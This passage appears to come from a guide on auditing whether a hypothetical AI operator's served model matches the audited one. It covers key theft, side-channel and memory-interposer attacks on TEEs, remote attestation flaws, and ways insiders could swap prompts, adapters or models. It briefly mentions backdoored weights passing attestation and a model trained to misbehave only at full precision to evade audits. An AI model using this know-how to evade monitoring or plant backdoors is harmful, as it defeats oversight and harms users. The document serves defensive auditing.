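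How the hackers got the key was still unknown when the panel finished its review. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory with the key inside. Microsoft thought staff had then moved this copy, called a crash dump, to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this explanation, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading theory was still that operational errors had let the key leave the protected system.

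Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key during its creation. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft found no evidence of a malicious insider and thought one unlikely. This is only modestly reassuring, because Microsoft lacked the records to establish how or when the key was stolen.

An auditor could have found several of the weaknesses without knowing about the thief:

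- A list of active keys with their creation and retirement dates would have shown from April 2021 that the 2016 key was overdue.
- A harmless test pass, signed with a consumer key and presented to a business mailbox, would have exposed the missing check once the mail system had that flaw, in 2022 or later.
- A forced crash of a spare signing server loaded with a dummy key would have shown whether keys could end up in crash dumps, and whether Microsoft's scanners would find them there.
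- A request for all records of access to the oldest active key would have shown how far back the logs went.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends rotating keys automatically, for example every month, and keeping them in isolated storage, using hardware security modules (HSMs) where feasible. It also wants cloud companies to keep access records for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. If the invented operator used a signing key for a year, it would need to keep the earliest records for at least three years.

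Microsoft did not detect the forged passes. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes through an alert it had written, using logs available only with a more expensive licence. The panel recommends recording every pass when the system issues it and rejecting any that are not on record. The same idea works well for model weights because an operator signs them only a few times a year. The auditor can match every signature on a released file with an entry in the HSM's log. A valid signature with no entry suggests either that the log is incomplete or that someone has a copy of the key.

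An ordinary compliance audit might have missed all this. The panel found that US government security requirements did not consistently call for sound key management.

### EUCLEAK and the certified chips

HSMs, smart cards and login tokens rely on chips to keep their keys secret. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted the private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token that plugs into a computer or phone, by recording the electromagnetic signals its chip gave off while signing. The flaw was in cryptographic software from the chip's manufacturer, Infineon. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the scheme's highest levels.

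The chip used a common signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, it chose a new secret number *k* and computed:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*)

In this formula, *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the message, and *r* and *s* form the signature that the chip sends out. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* for even one signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

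*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s* × *k* − *h*)

Infineon's software calculated *k*⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which is a series of divisions. The time each step took depended on the numbers involved, and the signals revealed this timing. The chip multiplied *k* by a random number to disguise it, but the random number was too short to protect *k*.

The attacker has to open the token's case and hold a probe just above the chip for a few minutes. The equipment is expensive, but a portable version fits in a backpack. Roche then needed about 24 hours of computing to recover the key, and estimated that more engineering could cut this to less than an hour. He did not study how to repair the case so that the owner wouldn't notice. He advises people to keep using the tokens because they protect well against fake login pages, which are a far more common problem.

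Unlike Roche, the evaluation laboratories can read the source code. If each of 80 evaluations had had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would have been 1.7 per cent. More likely, the evaluators shared a blind spot. Roche cites a 2020 paper that described this version of the algorithm as safe because nobody had published an attack on it. Repeated evaluations of the same software add much less assurance than their number suggests, as do five custodians who all answer to one manager.

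GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that the flaw affected not only login tokens but also the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM, with firmware older than 2.4.0. Infineon developed a fix, but most of the affected chips cannot receive it once they are in use, so their owners have to replace them. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) describes how the security consultancy NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack. Kondziela also notes that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable.

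Before the flaw became public, an auditor with four weeks had almost no chance of finding it. Roche's own project was spread over two years, with long breaks. But the auditor could have tested how much damage a cloned token would do. One way is to check whether the operator also requires a PIN, so that the token is not enough by itself. Another is to test whether the server checks the counter in many login tokens, which goes up with each login. If a server receives a count no higher than the last one, someone has probably cloned the token. The auditor can send an old count from a test token and see whether the server locks the account. The counter check catches a clone only after someone has used it, and a person with access to an administrator's account can do a lot of harm in one session.

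Since September 2024, the auditor has been able to run a much easier test by comparing the firmware version of every token and HSM with the public list of affected products. At the invented operator, checking the tokens of 40 administrators and five custodians would take an afternoon. The auditor should also ask how quickly the operator could replace every key held in one make of chip if someone discovered another flaw.

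An operator can reduce its dependence on one manufacturer by using two. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every connection between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The invented operator could require two signatures on its weights, from HSMs made by different companies. The auditor would have to look inside both HSMs to confirm that they differ, because products with different brand names may contain the same chip and cryptographic software.

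## Confirming that the served model is the audited one

Even signatures from two different HSMs show only that the hypothetical operator approved a particular weights file. Users receive only answers from the operator's 20,000 servers, and an insider can change those answers without changing the file, its hash or its signatures.

### Changing the answers without changing the weights

The table lists six ways to do this, and what the auditor would need to know to notice each one.

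| Part | What an insider could do | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add a sentence telling the model to favour one supplier | A hash of the whole prompt, as the model receives it |
| Adapter | Load extra weights trained on poisoned examples | A hash of every adapter the servers may load |
| Filter | Switch off a safety check for one account | The filter's version and its list of exceptions |
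| Compressed version | Serve a smaller, less precise copy of the model | A hash of the file that each server actually loads |
| Routing rule | Send one customer's requests to a different model | The rules, and every model they can reach |
| Server | Alter one server and leave the other 19,999 alone | A report from every server |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the serving software combines with the model as it runs. Developers use adapters to specialise a model cheaply. An adapter with a thousandth as many weights as the invented operator's model would take up a gigabyte. An insider could use it to change the model's behaviour without write access to the main weights file.

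Some of these changes may be made for innocent reasons. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 would shrink the operator's model from one terabyte to 250 gigabytes, and a manager who is short of GPUs on a busy day may see no harm in that. But the auditor tested the original, and the compressed copy may behave differently.

Selective changes are the hardest to detect from outside. If a routing rule sends the auditor's account to the audited model and one customer's account to a different model, the auditor's test prompts will all reach the audited model and won't reveal the substitution.

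### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation gives the auditor evidence from the server's own hardware. At the invented operator, it could work as follows:

1. An administrator starts a server. Before the serving software runs, a security processor inside the main chip hashes the software image, including the operating system and start-up settings. This hash is the measurement.
2. The software creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key in the TEE's protected memory.
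3. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, a hash of the new public key, and a random number that the checker has just sent. Only that chip holds the signing key, and a certificate from the manufacturer identifies the key as genuine.
4. The service that releases the data key checks the report. If it passes, the service sends the data key to the server, encrypted with the server's new public key.
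5. The server decrypts the weights and hashes them. It does the same for the prompt, adapters and filters, and stops if any hash differs from the approved one.
6. When a user connects, the user's device checks a report too. It then sets up an encrypted connection that only the holder of the matching private key can complete, so an administrator cannot divert the conversation to another machine and read it.

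*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives three checks for a server's report. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match a trusted list, and the random number must be the one the verifier just sent. Without the last check, an insider could replay an old report from a server that has since changed.

The checker also needs to know whether the chip's own firmware is up to date. AMD's chips calculate their signing key from a secret number and the firmware's version numbers (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., *Security and Privacy Assessment*, 2025), so a chip with old firmware signs with a different key, and a careful checker can refuse it. The GPU needs a separate report because the main chip's measurement does not cover it.

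Step 5 is easy to leave out. The weights usually reach the server after the security processor has taken the measurement, so the measurement covers them only indirectly, through the software that checks their hash. The auditor has to read that software and use a reproducible build to confirm that it matches the measurement.

The auditor must also find out who can edit the list of approved measurements. If any of the 40 administrators can add an entry alone, one of them can approve a malicious image and every later check will succeed. The operator could publish the list in a witnessed log and require two people to approve each entry.

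The auditor can test the whole arrangement by asking an administrator to change one word of the prompt on a spare server, load an unapproved adapter, start last year's software and replay yesterday's report. The server should refuse to run in the first two cases, and the key service should withhold the key in the last two. The auditor can also check that the records match. If 200 servers restart in a day, there should be 200 accepted reports and 200 releases of the data key.

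### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation shows which approved software a machine loaded, but not whether that software has flaws or hidden behaviour. If the approved serving software has a bug that lets an attacker run their own code, the server's reports will look the same before and after the attack. If someone put a backdoor in the weights before the operator signed them, all 20,000 servers will pass attestation while running the backdoored model.

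Bicakci makes the same distinction for a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. An applicant could verify that the agency applied the declared model and scoring rules to the unaltered application, but would learn nothing about whether the score was fair.

A report also shows that a chip is genuine and of the right kind, but not where it is or who owns it. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the report could come from a machine outside the company. An attacker who extracted the signing key from one chip, perhaps by attacking it physically, could sign false reports anywhere. The operator therefore needs a list of its own chips, and the checker has to reject reports from any other chip.

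### Attestable Audits

An auditor needs to keep the test questions secret from the developer, who may not want to hand over the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both parties send their material, encrypted, to a TEE, and that users later receive proof that they are talking to the audited model.

The design has three stages:

1. If the model is too large for the test machine, a TEE compresses it and publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed copy.
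2. The developer and the auditor each check a TEE's report, then send it the model, the test program and the questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious test code cannot interfere with the measurements. It then publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of all three to the score.
3. Another TEE serves the model to users, and refuses to load one whose hash does not match the published statements. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

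The threat model includes attackers who intercept or alter network traffic, and attackers with administrator or physical access who copy a machine's memory or return it to an earlier state. It excludes attempts to take the service down. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop physical attackers, a stronger assumption than some chip makers' own threat models support.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which result to believe. This protects the result but puts the weights and the questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could leak them.

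Insiders could exploit the first stage if a developer tests the compressed copy and then serves the original. The copy may approximate the original well enough to measure average accuracy, but a dishonest researcher could try to train the original to misbehave only at full precision. An auditor looking for tampering should therefore test the version that users will get.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and a Llama model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

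| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, inside the TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, four cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no TEE, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE roughly doubled the cost, and running without a GPU multiplied it by another 22, so the protected audit cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU run. Even so, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost the invented operator's auditor only about $290 at these rates. Time is the greater problem, because one such machine would need 31 days, longer than a four-week audit, even for a model with about a sixtieth as many weights as the operator's.

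### Attesting training data and chat sessions

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE that includes a GPU, combining Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. It also covers more of a model's history, since it can attest that a particular dataset was used for fine-tuning, that the fine-tuning produced a particular model, and that this model gave a particular answer.

Training data is especially hard to verify because it often doesn't fit in protected memory. It stays on a disk that the administrator controls, and the training program reads records from it in random order. The administrator could let the program hash a genuine dataset and then swap some records before it trains on them.

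Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it. If *dᵢ* is record number *i*, and the program reads *n* records once each, the combined hash is:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*dₙ*, *n*)

The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reading the records in random order does not affect *H*. Including each record's number exposes an administrator who substitutes one record for another. At the hypothetical operator, this would catch someone who added 250 poisoned documents to a dataset after its approval, but not someone who had them approved.

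The extra checks added less than 2.5 per cent to fine-tuning time. A chat session of 50 prompts took between 4 and 13 per cent longer, depending on the model. Attesting a single prompt caused a proportionally much larger slowdown. With the largest model, which had eight billion weights, the time rose from 15 seconds to 43. (Chantasantitam and colleagues report this as a 66 per cent overhead because they divide the added time by the new total.) These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

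Hashing the model seems to account for most of the added time in the single-prompt test, since it took about 27 seconds both there and in the longer session. At the same speed, hashing the hypothetical operator's terabyte of weights would take half an hour. The operator would therefore have to hash the weights once, when a server loads them, and rely on protected memory to keep them unchanged.

The threat model assumes that the attacker fully controls the host machine, its disks and the network. It excludes side channels, such as clues from timing, and physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a protocol-checking program to confirm that their design meets its goals under these assumptions. An auditor could use such a system as evidence against tampering by the 40 administrators, but not by a technician who has half an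 hour at an open rack.

### The cost on Blackwell GPUs

Both prototypes used small models on a single processor or GPU. The invented operator's model needs several GPUs working together, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues said this was not yet possible with protected GPUs. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run models of up to 397 billion weights on as many as eight NVIDIA B200s (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). They ran each test on the same machine with protection on and off.

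| Work | Speed lost with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, improved software | Usually about 1% or less, up to 6.5% for some long requests |
| One GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-weight model | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10 to 13% |

The GPU's calculations are hardly any slower. The delay comes from encrypting the commands and data that pass between chips. Protection added about 12 microseconds to the time needed to send each command. One widely used serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer, enough to explain why a step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Traffic between GPUs also slows down, and better software can only partly avoid that.

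The figure of 1 to 3 per cent may be too low for the invented operator, because it applies to fairly long answers and this operator's average about 500 tokens. In the closest test, with 512 tokens in and 512 out on eight GPUs, the loss was 7.4 per cent, give or take about two points. If all 20,000 servers were already busy, the operator would need about 1,600 more to make up for that loss. If badly configured software raised the loss to 35 per cent, it would need about 10,800 more, and managers would have a strong reason to switch protection off. The auditor should confirm from the GPU reports that protection is on.

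Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works or measure how long attestation takes. They work for the company Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, so the operator should repeat the measurements with its own model and traffic.

### Apple's public software log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes its servers' software images and records their measurements in a public log, which it can add to but cannot edit without detection. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers attested to be running software from the log can read it. An Apple administrator who started a server with unlogged software would therefore receive nothing readable, and anyone could study a malicious version that was in the log.

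The public log makes secret substitutions much harder, but an entry does not mean that anyone has examined the software. Apple has released the source code for only some of its components, so outsiders have to study much of the system in compiled form. Apple also designs the chips, so a user who distrusts it has no separate hardware maker to rely on.

### The WhatsApp audits

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their unread messages. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, but the model has to read them, so Meta runs the model in TEEs built on AMD and NVIDIA chips. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone checks the TEE's measurements before it sends anything. Another company, Cloudflare, keeps a log of approved software images and of the hashes of the model's prompts.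 A third, Fastly, relays the requests so that Meta cannot see which user sent them.

Two security firms examined the system, and their reports are public. Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days on the work for one of them, NCC Group, in the first half of 2025, mainly reading source code. They made 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one low-risk problem open because of planned development.

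The other firm spent 12 weeks on its review and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, according to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Meta fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the remaining eight, which were all minor or informational, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

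| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the measurement | Use a setting to load malicious code | Reject dangerous settings | Trail of Bits |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | Invent a device that could read protected memory | Include the tables in the start-up checks | Trail of Bits |
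| Phones believed the firmware version stated in the report | Run firmware with known flaws and claim it was current | Read the version from AMD's signed certificate | Trail of Bits |
| Reports contained no random number from the phone | Break into one TEE once, then impersonate it indefinitely | Tie each report to one connection | Trail of Bits |
| Approvals of old software images never expired | Run an old image with known flaws | Add a date to each approval and check it | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
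| Meta itself supplied the keys that phones used to encrypt requests | Give chosen users special keys, which could help to single them out | Have another company vouch for the keys | Bakos Lang and colleagues |

An insider could have used the first flaw to defeat attestation without breaking any cryptography. A Meta employee could have added a setting called LD_PRELOAD, which makes a program load an extra library when it starts. That library could have copied every message, and the phone would still have received a valid report because the measured software had not changed. At the invented operator, an insider could use the same method to replace the prompt or the model's answers.

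An auditor who only checked that reports were valid would have missed all six. Trail of Bits thinks Meta would have found many of the problems it reported by testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input. This is a good reason for the auditor's administrator to try loading bad settings as well as confirming that good ones work.

In their review, Bakos Lang and colleagues did not examine the services run by Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, or the many outside libraries. Meta was still changing the code, so the version they read may differ from the one it launched. They conclude users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour in the closed-source parts, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Both companies have contracts with Meta, not with the users.

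Physical access was another weak point. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the public logs identified Meta's own chips. Trail of Bits found that AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks and that Meta needed further controls on which chips to trust. Meta has since published a list of its authorised machines. Outsiders still cannot rebuild all the software, so they cannot fully confirm what the approved measurements represent.

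### Comparing the outputs

An auditor who does not trust the hardware can compare answers from the live service with answers from a trusted copy of the audited model. Models usually generate text partly at random, so two unmodified copies can answer the same prompt differently. The auditor therefore has to compare how often each answer appears.

Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a certain question 70 per cent of the time, and an altered version 60 per cent. The auditor would need about 350 answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the altered version said "yes" 69 per cent of the time, the auditor would need about 33,000 from each. Using many different questions helps, because an altered model may differ much more on some than on others.

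These tests take few resources and require only a trusted copy of the model from the operator. They suit the automated monitoring that Brundage and colleagues recommend, because changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. But running the test daily would give an operator about 18 false alarms a year, so it would need a stricter threshold or a second test to check each alarm.

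Insiders can also evade the tests by recognising the auditor's account or prompts. Even if they can't, a single altered server is hard to find. If the auditor sent 10,000 prompts and the hypothetical operator spread them at random over its 20,000 servers, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one prompt reached the altered server.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

The auditor can instead check answers that real users received. The operator records each prompt and answer, and the auditor picks some at random and runs them through the trusted copy. The copy can process a whole recorded answer at once, which is faster than generating a new one. The auditor can then see which token the copy would have produced at each point.

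Because GPUs round slightly differently, even the audited model's answers may not match the trusted copy's exactly. Suppose the operator switches off random word choice, and the audited model then matches the trusted copy on 99.9 per cent of tokens while a compressed model matches on 98 per cent. A 500-token answer would contain 0.5 mismatches on average from the audited model and 10 from the compressed one. If the auditor flagged every answer with five or more mismatches, the test would catch about 97 per cent of the compressed model's answers and wrongly flag about one in 6,000 of the audited model's.

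The number of answers to check depends on how many the insider altered. The table assumes ten million answers a day and a test that always detects an altered answer.

| Altered answers in a day | Answers to check for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the day's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000, or 1% of the total | 300 | 0.003% |
| 500, or all those from one server | 60,000 | 0.6% |
| 10, all to one customer | 2.6 million | 26% |

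Recomputation is therefore practical for finding widespread changes or a single bad server, but expensive for finding an attack on one customer. It also depends on accurate records. An insider who alters a server could send the user one answer and record another, so some users' devices should keep copies of the answers they receive for the auditor to compare. The operator should also commit to each day's records before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Checking real conversations raises the same privacy problems as logging them, although running the trusted copy of the model in a TEE could help.

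### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for trusted hardware or sampling. The operator would publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights. It would then send each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from the user's prompt, and the user could check the proof without seeing the weights. An administrator who served a different model could not produce a valid proof.

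The proofs, however, take a lot of computation to produce. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower than their TEE approach, which was itself slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to verify a single step in training VGG11, an image-recognition model that is tiny by current standards. In April 2026, Bicakci still judged the method prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of weights, and the invented operator's model has 500 billion.

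## Examining the hardware and the building

Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for large models, so the hypothetical operator's evidence about its 20,000 servers comes largely from attestation, which depends on the hardware. The testable claim about administrators assumed that the hardware was genuine and that nobody had physically tampered with it. If the certificate also covers technicians, the auditor can't assume this and has to examine the machines and the rooms that hold them.

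### What a technician can do that an administrator cannot

Administrators act through software, and a TEE can block software from reading protected memory. A technician at an open rack has other options.

| Act at the rack | What it adds to an administrator's rights | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Put a device between the processor and its memory | Reading, and sometimes changing, data that the TEE hides from the operating system | Mainly control of the room, since current server chips do not fully prevent it |
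| Rewrite firmware directly on its chip | Avoiding the software that checks updates | Start-up measurements, if they cover that firmware |
| Swap a network card or controller | A part with hidden functions that the server's logs may not show | Checking parts against the manufacturer's records |
| Plug a device into a port | A way in without an account | Disabled ports, and alerts for new devices |
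| Remove a drive | A copy of its contents without any network traffic | Encryption, if the key is not on the same drive |

The weights of a running model are mostly in the GPUs' own memory, which manufacturers usually build into the same package as the GPU, so fitting a device between the GPU and that memory would be very difficult. The main processor's memory is easier to reach because it comes in modules that plug into slots. It holds programs and keys that the GPU's protection depends on, and the cheapest recent attacks start with this memory.

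### TEE.fail

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and can record or alter the data passing between them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that such a recording can be enough to steal keys on current Intel and AMD servers, even though TEEs encrypt memory.

Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date and extracted the key that certifies attestation reports. They could then use any computer to sign a false report that a checker would accept as genuine. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

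The researchers also ran work outside any protection and still passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation, by presenting another computer's GPU report as their own. The programs they ran this way included a front end for a language model. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This attack did not expose the attestation key, because AMD's chips keep it in a separate security processor.

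Someone who extracted an attestation key from one of the hypothetical operator's servers could forge an attestation report, use it to get the weight-encryption key from the key service, and decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. The auditor would still see valid reports from all 20,000 servers.

Requiring two kinds of access offers some protection. Suppose the operator's two sites employ 25 technicians, none of whom is an administrator. An administrator would then normally have to recruit a technician, although 40 administrators and 25 technicians make 1,000 possible pairs. The auditor can check whether any administrator's badge opens the server rooms. The auditor should also ask a technician to start a spare server from a USB drive. If that works, the technician can control the operating system without anyone's help.

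When the research came out, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, according to The Hacker News (2025). This is weak reassurance, because an attacker could remove the interposer afterwards and the forged reports would look normal.

### Related attacks on memory

Researchers have published several similar attacks. The table refers to the chipmakers' TEEs by name. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

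| Attack | Equipment | TEEs affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | A memory module that reports twice its real size | SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | A device that only reads traffic, about $1,000 | SGX | Stolen attestation keys and forged reports |
| Battering RAM | A device that redirects traffic, under $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Reading and changing SGX memory, and false reports on AMD servers |
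| TEE.fail | A device that only reads traffic, under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Stolen attestation keys on Intel, and other stolen keys on AMD |
| DDRop | A device that discards some writes, under $200 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | A processor that treats old data as current |

WireTap and Battering RAM work only on DDR4, an older generation of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Replacing DDR4 servers would prevent both attacks but not TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5.

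BadRAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. AMD responded by adding a start-up check for duplicate addresses. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the attestation report records whether the check finished. But Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that Battering RAM creates its duplicate addresses after start-up, when the usual checks have stopped. An auditor who sees a completed check can therefore rule out BadRAM but not Battering RAM.

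The DDRop attack became public in September 2026. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that it requires control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. The attack could make a serving system's processor act on an old setting or permission even though the software wrote the new one correctly.

### Why a software update cannot fix the encryption

The server TEEs from Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value as long as the key stays the same. If one address holds either "yes" or "no", someone watching the memory traffic will see only two encrypted values there. If they know the answer was "yes" once, they can read every later answer without the key.

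A stronger design would mix in a number that changes with every write, so that "yes" looks different each time it is encrypted. Intel once used this approach in processors for personal computers, where it had to protect much less memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the change to deterministic encryption as a way to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

The changing numbers need storage. If a processor kept an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, the counters for one terabyte of memory would take up another 125 gigabytes. The processor would also have to stop an attacker from restoring an old counter along with the old data, which requires more checks each time it reads from memory.

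The encryption engine is part of the chip, and Intel has indicated that it cannot change the engine with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Programmers can add random data to sensitive values so that the values do not repeat, but doing this throughout a program is likely to take substantial resources.

Some newer Intel processors have an optional integrity mode, which Intel recommends as extra protection against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM. An auditor can check that it is switched on. The mode would not stop a device that only reads memory traffic.

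### The chipmakers' exclusions

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice of the same date. Intel had already declined to add WireTap and Battering RAM to the public list of vulnerabilities, saying it had never promised that its memory encryption would stop them.

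As Asad and colleagues explain, SEV-SNP's design therefore assumes that a cloud company may attack through the server software it runs but will not attack the running hardware. They argue that the recent attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. Schneier (2025) disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to protect against.

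The chipmakers' documents support Asad and colleagues on what the products promise. Schneier's reading is closer to what a customer would expect when told that even the operator cannot see the data. Either way, for an auditor, a TEE is not sufficient evidence against a technician who can open a running server, so the certificate must either exclude that attack or rely on evidence about the building.

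The exclusion covers only some physical attacks. Memory encryption is meant to protect data if a technician removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere. The auditor should therefore distinguish access to running servers from access to parts that are switched off or in storage.

### Attacks that need nobody in the building

An attestation report can be untrustworthy even if the building is perfectly guarded. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from an AMD Milan processor, part of the first generation with SEV-SNP.

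AMD's chips use a secret to calculate a different signing key for each firmware version, so anyone who has that secret can forge a report for any version.

The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard. The management plane often provides both. At the hypothetical operator, an administrator with those rights might be able to carry out the attack from home, so the badge records would not show it.

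Asad and colleagues note that AMD had patched the flaw the attack starts from. But the patch is not enough on Milan, because the attacker can restore older, vulnerable firmware and then extract the secret. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, since their attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. The earlier disclosure may be a reason not to count the flaw twice, but it does not make a report from a Milan server more reliable.

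Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan chips, so the auditor can respond by having the operator list the processor in every server. The auditor then does not accept attestation from Milan chips as evidence of protection against administrators who control the firmware. The operator can replace the Milan servers or stop them from receiving the weights.

Tom's Hardware reported that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on newer AMD servers, in April 2026. It gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and can forge attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100 per cent success rate without physical access.

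In November 2026, The Hacker News reported two more attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall. Both let someone who controls the host read protected data, and Mior can also change memory and fake the attestation report. AMD dated its fixes 12 August but planned to give server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. An operator audited in October could have installed every update its server maker offered and still been vulnerable.

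The auditor should record which fixes each server has and confirm that the key service rejects servers without them. Recent AMD reports list the active protections, which makes this easier than relying on a version number. The auditor can test the rejection by asking an administrator to install old firmware on a spare server and checking that the key service refuses that server.

### Tying a machine to a known site

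An attestation report does not show where a machine is, so an attacker could present reports from a server at home. The operator can prevent this by accepting only machines it has linked to a known site.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second report from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records what a machine loads at start-up. The cloud company certifies the module as part of its equipment. A checker confirms that the two reports describe the same machine, which stops an attacker from combining a report from a machine at home with one from the data centre. The prototype runs on Intel TDX servers at Google Cloud. AMD's design does not yet provide all the measurements the method needs.

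Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data-centre company will not attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This reasoning is plausible for a large company but much less so for one of its technicians, who might gain more from a bribe than they would lose by being fired.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. The company that controls the servers signs a certificate for each processor's unique ID. The checker verifies the usual attestation report and confirms that the ID in it matches a certificate. If the company sells a server or suspects tampering, it can cancel the certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

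In Sakurai's tests, issuing a certificate took at most about seven milliseconds, so issuing 20,000 would take under three minutes of computing. Checking a certificate added about five milliseconds to each attestation. Confirming that every number belongs to a server in the building is the slow part. Sakurai also argues that avoiding a Trusted Platform Module saves hundreds of milliseconds, a negligible gain for a server that takes minutes to load a terabyte of weights.

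TEE Anchor does not cover attackers who can physically reach the company's machines. A technician who extracts the attestation key from one of these machines can forge reports with an approved identification number, and the checker will accept them. The method therefore helps against outsiders and insiders working from home, but not against a technician in the server room.

Customers also have to trust the company's list. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a public register of processors and their locations. Its members may visit to confirm a machine's location or attach radio tags that show tampering, and a majority must approve each addition to the register. Sakurai considers these measures costly, but they may be worthwhile for the hypothetical operator's customers because one dishonest employee could not add a server to the register alone.

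To test such a list, the auditor can place a genuine server outside the data centre and ask an administrator to make the key service accept it. If one administrator can add the server's number, the list does not protect against that administrator.

### The building and the second person

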